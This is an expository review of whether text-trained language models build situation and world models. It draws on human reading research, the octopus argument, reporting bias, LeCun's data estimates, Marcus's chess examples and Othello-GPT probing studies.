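# Whether text-trained AI systems build commonsense and causal models of the situations they read about

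## What human readers build when they read a text

A situation model is a representation of the situation a text describes, including who is where, what has happened, and what caused it. The term comes from the psychology of reading, where it refers to what people remember of a story after they forget its exact wording. A situation model usually includes much that the text never states. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely from text and can also answer questions about stories. Researchers disagree about whether they do so by building anything like a situation model. Some hold that training on text alone cannot produce situation models, some that predicting text well requires them, and some that systems end up with partial and inconsistent ones. All of them take their vocabulary, and many of their tests, from research on human readers.

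In an early experiment in that research, reported in *Sentence memory*, Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972) had people listen to sentences and later asked which ones they recognised. One sentence was "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." People often wrongly recognised a version that ended in "it" instead of "them". They rarely made this mistake when the turtles in the original sentence rested beside the log.

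Listeners mixed up sentences that described the same scene, as one would expect if they remembered the scene rather than the wording. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so both sentences describe one scene. If the turtles are beside the log, the two sentences put the fish in different places. Memory for words cannot explain why listeners confused one pair and not the other, because the sentences in each pair differ by the same pronoun. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) points out that memory for what each clause means cannot explain it either, because the difference in clause meaning is also equal across the two pairs.

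This well-known effect does not appear in every test. In the first of four experiments using the same method, Jahn (2004) found it only when the text signalled that the spatial relation mattered causally. Rachev (2025) repeated the test of Bransford and colleagues in Bulgarian and found no significant difference of the predicted kind, though a public record of replications lists that attempt as uninformative. So people can store a layout in place of a sentence, but they may not always do so when they read. Zwaan and Radvansky had already concluded that readers can keep track of space in general when asked to, but that the evidence that they do so unprompted was not strong.

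### Surface form, textbase and situation model

In 1983 the linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed that a reader represents a text at three levels. The surface form is the exact wording and syntax, which Graesser and Zwaan observe that readers usually retain only for the clause they are reading. The textbase holds the meanings of the text's own clauses, without their exact wording. The reader forms the situation model by combining those meanings with knowledge. Van Dijk and Kintsch, as quoted by Gernsbacher, described it as a "cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons" and whatever else the text is about.

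Zwaan and Radvansky use a small story that shows the levels well, shortened and lightly reworded here: Peter took the elevator to the fifth floor. He wanted to hear what his professor thought of his draft. He knocked on the office door. The professor looked up.

The surface representation keeps the exact words, such as "elevator" rather than "lift", and the order of the four sentences. The textbase is a set of propositions, each made of an action or property and the things it applies to: Peter took an elevator, Peter knocked on a door, the professor looked up. It links propositions that share a participant. The situation model adds what the reader infers. Peter is inside a building with at least five floors. He is probably a student, the draft is his own work, and the professor has presumably had time to read it. The professor is behind the door, and he looked up because of the knock. The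 story doesn't contain the word "because", but a reader has to infer that link to understand what happened.

Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* discusses two sentences from a school text on the heart, which explain that blood flows from the atria to the ventricles through openings called valves. A reader with only a correct textbase could recite the sentences and say that they were about valves, but could not work out how the heart behaves. That requires a picture of how the chambers are arranged, which the reader must get from earlier text or prior knowledge.

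How could an experimenter tell which level someone is relying on? Fletcher and Chrysler (1990) found a neat way, which Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*, describe. Their subjects read about George, a rich man who collects art treasures. The story fixes the price order of five objects, from a rug (also called a carpet) up through a painting, a necklace and a vase to a statue. One sentence mentions that the necklace cost more than the carpet. Subjects later saw that sentence without its last word and had to choose between two endings:

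- "Carpet" or "rug": the two words name the same object, so only memory for the wording helps.
- "Carpet" or "painting": the necklace did cost more than the painting, so both endings are true in the story, but only one was stated.
- "Carpet" or "vase": the vase cost more than the necklace, so the wrong ending contradicts the story.

People chose the correct ending more often than chance when the two endings differed only by a synonym, more often still when one gave a fact the text had stated and the other a fact it had not, and most often when the wrong ending would also have made the story false. Accuracy rose with each added level at which the two endings differed.

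The levels also seem to fade at different rates. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analysed an experiment by Susan Zimny, who wrote 18 short texts about routine events, such as Nick going to the movies. She then asked readers whether they had seen certain sentences: originals, paraphrases, inferences such as Nick wanting to see a film, and new sentences. If people accept originals more readily than paraphrases, they remember the wording. Accepting paraphrases more readily than inferences suggests memory for the textbase, and accepting inferences more readily than new sentences that merely suit the context suggests memory for the situation model. Readers showed memory for wording only on the immediate test. Their memory for the textbase weakened over four days but did not disappear, and their memory for the situation held steady.

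Kintsch and colleagues warn that these rates depend on the task and the material, and that in other settings people remember wording and forget situations. Zimny built her texts from routines because for most texts nobody knows in advance what situation model a reader will form. But readers already knew how a trip to the movies goes, so some of what lasted four days may have been general knowledge rather than memory of Nick's evening.

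Also in 1983, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models*, which developed the same idea from the study of reasoning. A mental model in his sense has the structure of the thing it represents, much as an architect's model has the structure of a building. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, traces the idea back to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind constructs small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Reasoning with a model differs from reasoning by rule. Told that a turtle sat on a log and a fish swam under it, a person can work out that the turtle is above the fish by applying a rule (whatever is on top of a thing is higher than whatever is underneath it). Or, as Kintsch and Rawson put it, the person can picture the scene and see that the turtle is above the fish. Both methods give the same answer, so the answer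 alone doesn't show which one the person used.

Memory tests can sometimes show whether readers have built a model of the situation a text describes. Zwaan and Radvansky report an experiment by Mani and Johnson-Laird (1982), who gave people descriptions of objects laid out on a plane. Some descriptions fitted only one arrangement and others fitted several. People remembered the gist of the first kind better and were more likely to "recognise" true statements that they had never read. With the second kind, they remembered the exact words better. Apparently they built a model when the text allowed only one, and otherwise relied on their memory of the sentences.

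If readers build a model of the situation a story describes, the medium of the story should matter little. Gernsbacher, Varner and Faust (1990), whose results the same review reports, tested college students on written, spoken and picture stories. Scores for written and spoken stories correlated at .92, for written and picture stories at .82, and for spoken and picture stories at .72. A shared skill in building situation models would produce correlations like these, but differences in attention or general ability would also produce them to some degree.

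### What readers keep track of

Johnson-Laird used a football game as his example. A model of a game has to include when and where events happen, how they cause one another, and players who act on intentions within the rules. Zwaan and Radvansky sort this information into five dimensions: time, space, causation, motivation, and the people and objects involved. Designers of reading tests for machines have since made a "template of understanding" from similar categories.

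Peter's visit shows how the dimensions work together. After the first sentence, the reader's model contains Peter, a place (some building) and a time (before the telling, given the past tense). The second sentence adds the professor and a goal for Peter. Nothing signals a jump in time or place, so the reader assumes none. The reader takes "he" in the third sentence to be Peter and the knock to be a step towards his goal, then links the fourth sentence to the third by cause. The reader integrates each new clause into the model built so far, which Zwaan and Radvansky call updating. Updating is easier the more dimensions the clause shares with the relevant parts of the model.

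The dimensions also determine which earlier facts stay readily available in memory. If Peter met a friend by the elevator and chatted for a paragraph, his wish to see the professor would stay active in the reader's mind because he hasn't yet fulfilled it. Objects also stay more available when they remain with a character. In an experiment by Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), people read that John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, they had to say whether the word "sweatshirt" had appeared. They were slower when he had taken it off, even though the word was equally far back in both texts.

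Causation seems to be the dimension that readers track most reliably. Zwaan and Radvansky conclude from many kinds of evidence that readers track it routinely, but they don't conclude the same about space. Jahn's version of the turtle experiment fits with this, because readers remembered the spatial layout when it was relevant to what caused what.

### What the text leaves out

Writers leave out what they expect everyone to know. In an example from Kintsch and Rawson, Fred parks his car and then locks the door. Readers infer that the door is the car's, though the text doesn't say so. *Training Inference Making Skills Using a Situation Model Approach Improves Reading Comprehension* (Bos, De Koning and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which Peter puts a candle-lit cake on the table and wonders what present his little sister will get. Readers infer that it is her birthday and not Christmas.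 They use commonsense knowledge about objects, people and ordinary events to build a scene from a few clauses.

Readers often supply causes that a text leaves out. McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, give an example in two sentences, the first saying that John spread jam on some bread and the second that the knife had been dipped in poison. Neither sentence mentions any danger. A reader assumes that John used that knife, concludes that there is now poison on the bread, and sees that John may die if he eats it. The reader draws this conclusion about John and this slice from general knowledge, such as that substances rub off and that people eat bread with jam on it.

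Psychologists have observed readers drawing on such knowledge. In experiments by Murray Singer and colleagues, which Zwaan and Radvansky describe, people read either that Mark poured a bucket of water on a bonfire or that he placed the bucket by the bonfire. They then read that the bonfire went out. When asked whether water extinguishes fire, they answered faster if they had read that Mark poured the water. All the readers already knew the fact, but only those who needed it to connect the two events had just brought it to mind.

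Readers don't draw every possible inference, and how much they infer unprompted is an old dispute. People who read that clouds gathered and that the downpour lasted ten minutes infer that the clouds brought the rain. If they read only about the clouds, they do not necessarily predict rain, according to Kintsch and Rawson. What people infer also depends on why they are reading. Singer and Halldorson (1996) found that people told to proofread showed no sign of inferring why a character had phoned the dentist, although people reading normally did. People read both with and without a situation model, and *Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* (2015), a review chapter, concludes that the two differ in kind.

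### Scripts and world models

A script, which is stored knowledge of a typical sequence of events, is easy to mistake for a situation model. The standard example is the restaurant script of Roger Schank and Robert Abelson (1977), which covers who is normally present, what objects they use, and the order in which people sit down, order, eat and pay. Zwaan and Radvansky treat the script as a type and the situation model as a token of it. The script is about restaurant visits in general, while a situation model is about lunch at Chez Pierre on Thursday, October 14, 1997. Readers use scripts to build situation models, so the two usually agree, but they differ when a story departs from routine. If a fire alarm empties the restaurant before the bill arrives, the script still includes paying, while a model of this particular lunch represents the diners as outside and not having paid.

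A world model is broader than a script. It is a general representation of how some domain works, which can be used to make predictions about new cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* describes one proposal, in which people turn what they see into an internal physical scene and then advance it step by step to predict what will happen next. The rules for advancing any scene belong to the world model, while the particular scene, such as a specific stack of blocks, plays the part of the situation model.

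Frank and colleagues built a program in which the two are easy to tell apart. Its miniature world has two characters, Bob and Jilly, and 14 basic events, such as rain, Bob being outside, or Jilly winning. A situation is a full list of which events are and are not happening at one moment. The program's general knowledge consists of regularities across moments: nobody plays soccer indoors or computer games outdoors, sunshine makes it likelier that the two are outside, and a tired player is less likely to win at the next step. It extracts these regularities from a sequence of 250 example situations, and it stores each event as 150 numbers between 0 and 1. If μᵢ(p) is the i-th number for event p, then the program's degree of belief in p, given that q is happening, is

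Σ μᵢ(p)μᵢ(q) / Σ μᵢ(q)

with both sums running over all 150 positions. The ratio is high when the positions that are large for q are large for p as well. So if a story mentions only that Bob is playing a computer game, the program can fill in that he is indoors. What it then holds about Bob at this moment is a situation model. The stored numbers, which serve for any story set in that world, are a world model, and the program could have them all in place without having read a story.

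### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's connection weights to make that token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. To write, the model picks a token from among the probable ones, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

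The scoring covers only tokens, not the representations the network forms. McClelland and colleagues trace interest in these representations to a tiny network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1990 on sentences such as "man eats bread". Although nobody told the network what a noun was, its internal representations of words grouped into nouns and verbs, and into recognisable subgroups, because words that led to similar predictions ended up with similar representations.

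These representations are lists of numbers that together make up the network's internal activity. Each token enters as one such list and passes through many layers of computation. In most current systems, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token take in information from others. McClelland and colleagues illustrate it with "John hit the ball with the bat". The network forms a query from "bat", compares it with the lists for the other words, and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to blend the lists. "Hit" gets a large weight, which shifts the representation of "bat" towards the sporting kind and away from the animal. If a model represents Peter, his professor and the knock while it reads, it must do so in this internal activity.

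Because the network produces probabilities, researchers can measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In another story from McClelland and colleagues, John leaves beer in a cooler, someone takes the beer out, and John later opens the cooler. Readers expect the sentence "John discovers that the beer is" to end with "gone". If someone took the ice instead, they expect "warm". Researchers can check whether a model's surprisal at the two words shifts to match, without asking the model any questions. Such a shift would show that the model's predictions are sensitive to what was taken, but not how the model produces them.

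A network trained only to continue text is poorly suited to conversation, because a likely continuation of a question may be another question. To make a chatbot, developers therefore train the network further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on ratings or automatic checks of its own answers. Many chatbots also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so part of their reasoning can be in the text they produce rather than in the network's internal activity.

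Researchers study a network's internal activity with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a given fact from that activity. For example, researchers might record the activity while a model reads hundreds of stories, train the classifier to tell whether the main character is in the corridor or the office, and then test it on new stories. Success shows that the activity carries information about the character's location, but not that the network uses that information when it answers. An intervention changes the activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers might shift the pattern from "corridor" to "office" and then ask where the character is. If the answer changes to "office", the altered activity helps produce that answer, but this does not show that the network represents the rest of the situation.

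Suppose a system reads about Peter and, when asked why the professor looked up, answers that Peter had knocked. It might have represented the professor behind a door, hearing the noise, or it might equally have relied on how often people in other stories look up after a knock. The question is whether a system that answers questions about a text represents the situation the text describes or reaches its answers some other way.

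## The case that training on text alone cannot produce models of situations

Sceptics hold that a system trained only on text must reach its answers about Peter and the professor without a model of the situation, because nothing in its training ties the word "knock" to an actual knock. Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wrote that language alone could not bring a system close to human intelligence even if the training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". Melanie Mitchell quotes them in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, where she also cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

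Human intelligence requires much more than a model of Peter's visit, and the sceptics' arguments differ in how much they would rule out.

### The octopus argument

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, which contains the best-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a long Twitter discussion in 2018. Bender and Koller use "form" for whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Intents are about something other than language, as when a person who says "open the window" wants a window open.

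The argument then takes four steps:

1. Meaning relates forms to intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain forms and nothing else.
3. A learner who has only the forms cannot work out what they relate to.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

Bender and Koller support the third step with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

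The octopus handles small talk well because B's past replies are a good guide. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is and could not build the catapult, but B often praised A's ideas, so it sends praise, and A may suspect nothing. Finally, A writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus can't work out the reply from the old messages. To help, it would have to think about bears and sticks, but it has only the words for them.

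Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Suppose a network trains on all the Java programs on a public website but never sees what any of them does when it runs. It might learn to write plausible Java. They say it would be unfair to then expect it to give a program's output.

The bear story's prediction about behaviour no longer holds. When Bender and Koller tried the message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced useless continuations, but chatbots now answer it sensibly. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model has read hiking guides, accounts of bear attacks and a lot of text about sticks. A defender of the argument can reply that the advice is still only form, and that an octopus that had read hiking guides would have no more idea of a bear than before. That reply preserves the conclusion, but if good advice about new predicaments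 does not count against the claim, no set of answers could, and the argument no longer predicts how well a system will answer questions about a story.

The third step is also open to doubt, because what people write about the world carries traces of how it is arranged. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling text "a projection of the world". In one example, readers of Bender and Koller's argument pointed out that public Java code includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. A learner could work out from these what Java programs do. Bender and Koller accepted this, but replied that someone would first have to build the learner to recognise and interpret tests, and that it would then be learning from more than form.

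A network may not need to be told what a unit test is to learn from one, because working out what the program does helps it predict the test's expected value. Ordinary prose contains something similar whenever a writer reports an action and then its result. Whether networks do learn from such pairs is an empirical question that the definition of form cannot settle.

### Meaning as a place among other meanings

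Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object to the first step instead. They start from conceptual role theory, the view in philosophy of mind that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. On this view, having the concept of a professor depends in large part on its links to concepts such as students, drafts, offices and universities. Links to actual professors matter less than the octopus argument requires. For example, people know what a unicorn is even though nobody has ever pointed to one.

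A network could learn such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that we can tell whether a model has meanings only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its design, training data or training task. If they are right, an argument like Bender and Koller's, which starts from the training data, can't establish its conclusion.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of the research, takes a middle position. It concludes that text alone yields the relational structure of a world model, citing human-like concepts of objects in a model trained only on text. This structure is coarser than a person's, since models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions within them. The review leaves open how much meaning the structure carries by itself.

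Relations do leave something out, because in one sense a learner cannot find out from text which side is left. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. The octopus would learn that most people are left-handed and that the British drive on the right. Everything it read would still fit together, so it could not discover the error, which a person with hands would notice at once.

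This gap may not matter much for reading stories, though. The swapped octopus could still work out that if the cup is left of the plate, and the plate is left of the vase, then the vase is not left of the cup. Bransford's listeners needed the same kind of knowledge about turtles, logs and fish. A situation model has to correctly represent where things are relative to each other and which events caused which. It could do that without the contact with real things that Bender and Koller require for meaning. Even if their argument is sound, then, a language model could still have situation models that lack this contact.

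### What people don't write down

Text might leave out facts that a reader needs, even if it is the right kind of evidence in principle. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme named this problem reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The paper counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" occurred about 18.5 million times, and the equivalent phrases for the spleen occurred 47,216 times, though nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

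The same pattern held for accidents. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled as aeroplanes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Someone who took these counts at face value would wrongly conclude that planes crash more often than motorcycles.

Gordon and Van Durme's explanation for the pattern is that writers try to tell readers things they don't already know and might care about, so they mention a blue pencil but not a yellow one. Writers state the most basic knowledge least often. Hardly anyone writes that a solid object keeps its shape, that a thing can't be in two places at once or that people don't walk through walls. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people either have this knowledge from birth or learn it by handling objects before they can speak. Readers use the same knowledge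 to place Peter on one side of a door and the professor on the other.

But unstated facts can still shape what people say. Gordon and Van Durme list several ways this happens. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses tend to break, and "the tree had no branches" is worth saying only because trees usually have them. The choice of verb can also be a clue to relative size, since people write about entering a house but never about a house entering them.

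Gordon and Van Durme were writing about programs that extract statements from text and count them, and they thought these indirect clues useful but no "silver bullet". A language model instead learns which words follow which contexts, so it can learn from the "but" in the sentence about the glass even if the general rule never appears in its training text. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early language models judged the plausibility of common but unmentioned actions and properties better than their training text would suggest. The same models overestimated very rare ones, which made that part of the bias worse. Those models are old, and later tests of commonsense are a better guide to what current systems have learned. The argument now supports only a narrower prediction, that models will tend to make errors about facts so plain that even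 the indirect clues are scarce.

### How much a child sees

LeCun argues that text records too little of the world for a system to learn a world model from it, and that the system has to observe the world instead. He defines a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he calls this a causal model and says that people use such models to plan in situations they have never met. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). LeCun has a stake in the question because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models from images, video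 and other sensor data (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026).

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, gives LeCun's calculation in full. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes (trillions of bytes), which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. By the age of four, then, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the model has through text, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

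LeCun's multiplication is correct, but his inputs have varied considerably. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. An undated clipping in the blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* gives his figure as one megabyte a second.

| Version | Text | Rate of vision | Four years of vision | Vision ÷ text |
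|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast | 20 TB | 20 MB/s | 1,152 TB | about 58 |
| *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* | 100 TB | 1 MB/s | 58 TB | about 0.6 |
| IT之家 | 60–90 TB | 2 MB/s | 115 TB | 1.3 to 1.9 |

Other estimates for the optic nerves run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would give 7 to 72 terabytes. The conclusion stayed the same while the ratio of the child's data to the text data fell from nearly sixty to about one. If the two amounts are equal, quantity can't explain the difference, as it might have when the child had fifty times more data, and the argument has to rest on what vision contains that text lacks.

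Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At LeCun's rate, a child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred megabytes and learns almost nothing about the world, while a reader can learn from a sixty-byte sentence that a bridge is out. In 2024 Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, suggested to LeCun that language is already highly compressed and so might hold enough information to build a world model. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and think, and that imagining how a bottle would look after a quarter turn has nothing to do with words. That may well be true of bottles, but it is a different argument, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. Children who are blind from birth also learn to follow stories, although they touch, hear and move about in the world that the stories describe.

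Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), a team that includes LeCun, came close to testing whether vision supplies what text lacks. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, they describe text as "a lossy compression of reality". They trained one network from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus a similar amount of other data, mostly raw video. If networks predict text less well because they lack knowledge of the visible world, the video should have helped. It made almost no difference. The second network predicted ordinary web text slightly better and a separate collection of notes slightly worse.

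This is weak evidence against LeCun. The networks were small, and they handled text and images partly in separate components, so what one component learned may not have reached the other. Predicting most web text may also not require much knowledge of how things look and move. The same team found that vision needs far more training data than language does, which is another reason not to compare the two byte for byte.

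LeCun's case is strongest for physical skill, where he says current systems are "completely helpless". Understanding Peter's visit to his professor requires little knowledge of that kind. It depends on knowing what people want and how they behave at a closed door, which people often write about.

### Illegal moves

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, bases his argument on the mistakes that AI systems make. In a June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he describes a world model as a lasting internal record of the things in some part of the world, which can be updated as they change. This is closer to a situation model than to what LeCun means by the term. In chess, such a model would record the position on the board rather than the rules.

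Chess is also his main example. A language model's training data includes many statements of the rules and records of many games, and the model can recite the rules on request. In the middle of a game, it may still try to move a piece through another. An ordinary chess program never does this, because its programmers gave it an explicit list of which piece stands on which square. Marcus concludes that language models keep no such record. He sees the failures on reasoning puzzles that Apple researchers had reported that month as part of the same problem.

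When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Marcus wrote that the problems remained, and cited the researcher Mathieu Acher on its chess play. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post with a summary by Claude, reports that language models still made illegal moves in July 2026 on ChessBench, a test of their chess play.

An illegal move shows that the system had lost track of the board at that point, not that it had never tracked it. Weak human players also make illegal moves when they play from a list of moves without seeing the board, and nobody infers that they have no idea where the pieces are. The frequency of the errors matters, as does whether they are more common in unfamiliar positions, where remembered games don't help. A system with no record of the board should start making errors almost as soon as a game departs from known sequences of moves.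 Marcus's examples are good evidence that the record is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

They also provide little evidence about text as such. Marcus blames the kind of network, and wants developers to build explicit, symbolic models into their systems. By his own account, the training data contained the information about chess.

### What "text-trained" covers in 2026

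The sceptics' claim is about systems trained only on text, and the best-known systems are no longer trained that way. The leading models of 2026 train on images as well as text, and their developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, which uses ratings or automatic checks of a system's own answers. LeCun explained to Manyika that if the answer is a program or a proof, a computer can run or check it.

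Both additions matter to the argument because they give a system more than text. Captioned photographs pair words with images. A network that writes a program and receives a score for what the program did gets what Bender and Koller left out of their Java example. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that a simulated one would do. So if one of these systems follows a complicated story without error, a sceptic can reasonably say that training on more than text helped. And if a system trained on millions of photographs makes a mistake, the mistake can hardly be blamed on training on text alone.

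Tong and colleagues point out that most systems that handle both images and text begin as language models and learn about images later, which makes it hard to tell what each stage of training taught them. Networks trained only on text provide cleaner evidence. These include older language models and small networks that researchers train for the purpose, such as one that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. If such a network represents the situation its text describes, the claim that text alone can't teach this is false. Failing to find such a representation wouldn't prove the claim, because the network may just have been too small.

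## The case that predicting text requires models of situations

On the model-building view, learning to predict text can teach a network to model the situations it reads about, which the sceptics deny. A network predicting the next word of every kind of text will do better if it represents what the text is about, so training should push it towards such representations. Ilya Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, says that a network trained this way learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people's hopes and motives.

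### The key and the chest

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gives an example of why prediction might need a situation model. A text describes a room with a chest that contains only an old key. The next sentence is "You pick up the key." After that, you might unlock a door with the key or do something unrelated, but you can't take an apple out of the chest, because it is now empty. A reader has to infer that the chest is empty from what was in it and what has been removed.

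A language model that gives a high probability to the sentence about the apple has less left for the sentences that can actually follow, so its training score is worse. Only the state of this chest at this point in the story rules the sentence out, since "You take the apple from the chest" is grammatical and chests often do have things in them. The same is true of the beer in John's cooler, and McClelland and colleagues point out that any amount of text can come between the removal of the beer and the word that depends on it. A system that used only the last few words would miss the connection.

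For a perfect predictor, the argument is close to a proof. It would have to expect similar events after two differently worded stories that describe the same situation, since much the same events can follow. It would also have to expect different events when changing a single word, such as "beer" to "ice", changes what happens next. In effect, it would sort texts by the situations they describe, at least where the difference could show up in later text. Real networks are not perfect predictors, so we need evidence to tell how much of this applies to them.

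### Information states

Dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that studies how each sentence changes what a text has established, can precisely describe what a reader of the key story must track. In this theory, a situation makes every proposition, such as contains(chest, key), either true or false. An information state is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. For an information state I and a proposition φ, I(φ) is T if φ is true in every situation in I, F if φ is false in every one, and ? if φ is true in some and false in others.

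A small version of the story needs four propositions: the key is in the chest, you have the key, the apple is in the chest, and someone has eaten the apple. Each can be true or false, which gives 16 combinations. Common sense rules out those in which the key is both in the chest and in your hand, or the apple is both eaten and in the chest. The remaining nine situations are all possible before the story begins. If the chest can hold only the key and the apple, it is empty when both are somewhere else.

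| Latest sentence | Key in chest | You have key | Apple in chest | Apple eaten | Chest empty | Situations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 9 |
| The only thing in the chest is an old key. | T | F | F | ? | F | 2 |
| You pick up the key. | F | T | F | ? | T | 2 |
| The apple is on the table. | F | T | F | F | T | 1 |

The first sentence rules out seven situations and leaves two, both with the key in the chest. For the second sentence, the reader has to change each remaining situation by moving the key from the chest to your hand, which makes "the chest is empty" true. If the reader only ruled out situations, none would be left. The third sentence rules out the situation in which someone has eaten the apple, but only for a reader who knows that eaten apples don't lie on tables.

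An information state defines what follows from a text, but a model doesn't have to store it as a list of situations. That list could be very long, since twenty independent propositions allow more than a million situations. The three labels (true, false and unknown) are more compact but lose information. If a story says that the chest holds either the key or the apple, both propositions are labelled unknown, and the labels don't record that the chest holds at least one of them. They also leave out degrees of belief, which a predictor needs. Li, Nye and Andreas used the labels as targets for probes of two language models, and recovered many of the facts but not all.

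### Othello-GPT

Checking whether a network represents a situation is easier for a board game than for a story, because nobody can list everything that is true in a story. In Othello, two players fill a board of 64 squares with black and white discs. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

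Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square except the four that start out full. The lists never mentioned colours or a board, and nothing told the network which squares were neighbours. Yet whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times since the discs were placed and which, like the emptiness of the chest, are left unstated.

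One version of the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had not seen, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another version, trained on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by championship players, had an error rate of 5.17%. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network. Its error rate on games with that opening was 0.02%.

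They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. More powerful nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they read an untrained network. Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that she was unimpressed at first, because a nonlinear probe is a small neural network and might itself be working out the board from a compressed list of moves.

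Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by training linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it was) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The network had been using a simple code that the first probes were not trained to detect. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for black has to combine whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

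Interventions showed that the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's reading of one disc's colour changed, then compared the moves the network ranked highest with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The two sets differed by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, where remembered games could not have helped. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single list of numbers to the network's activity.

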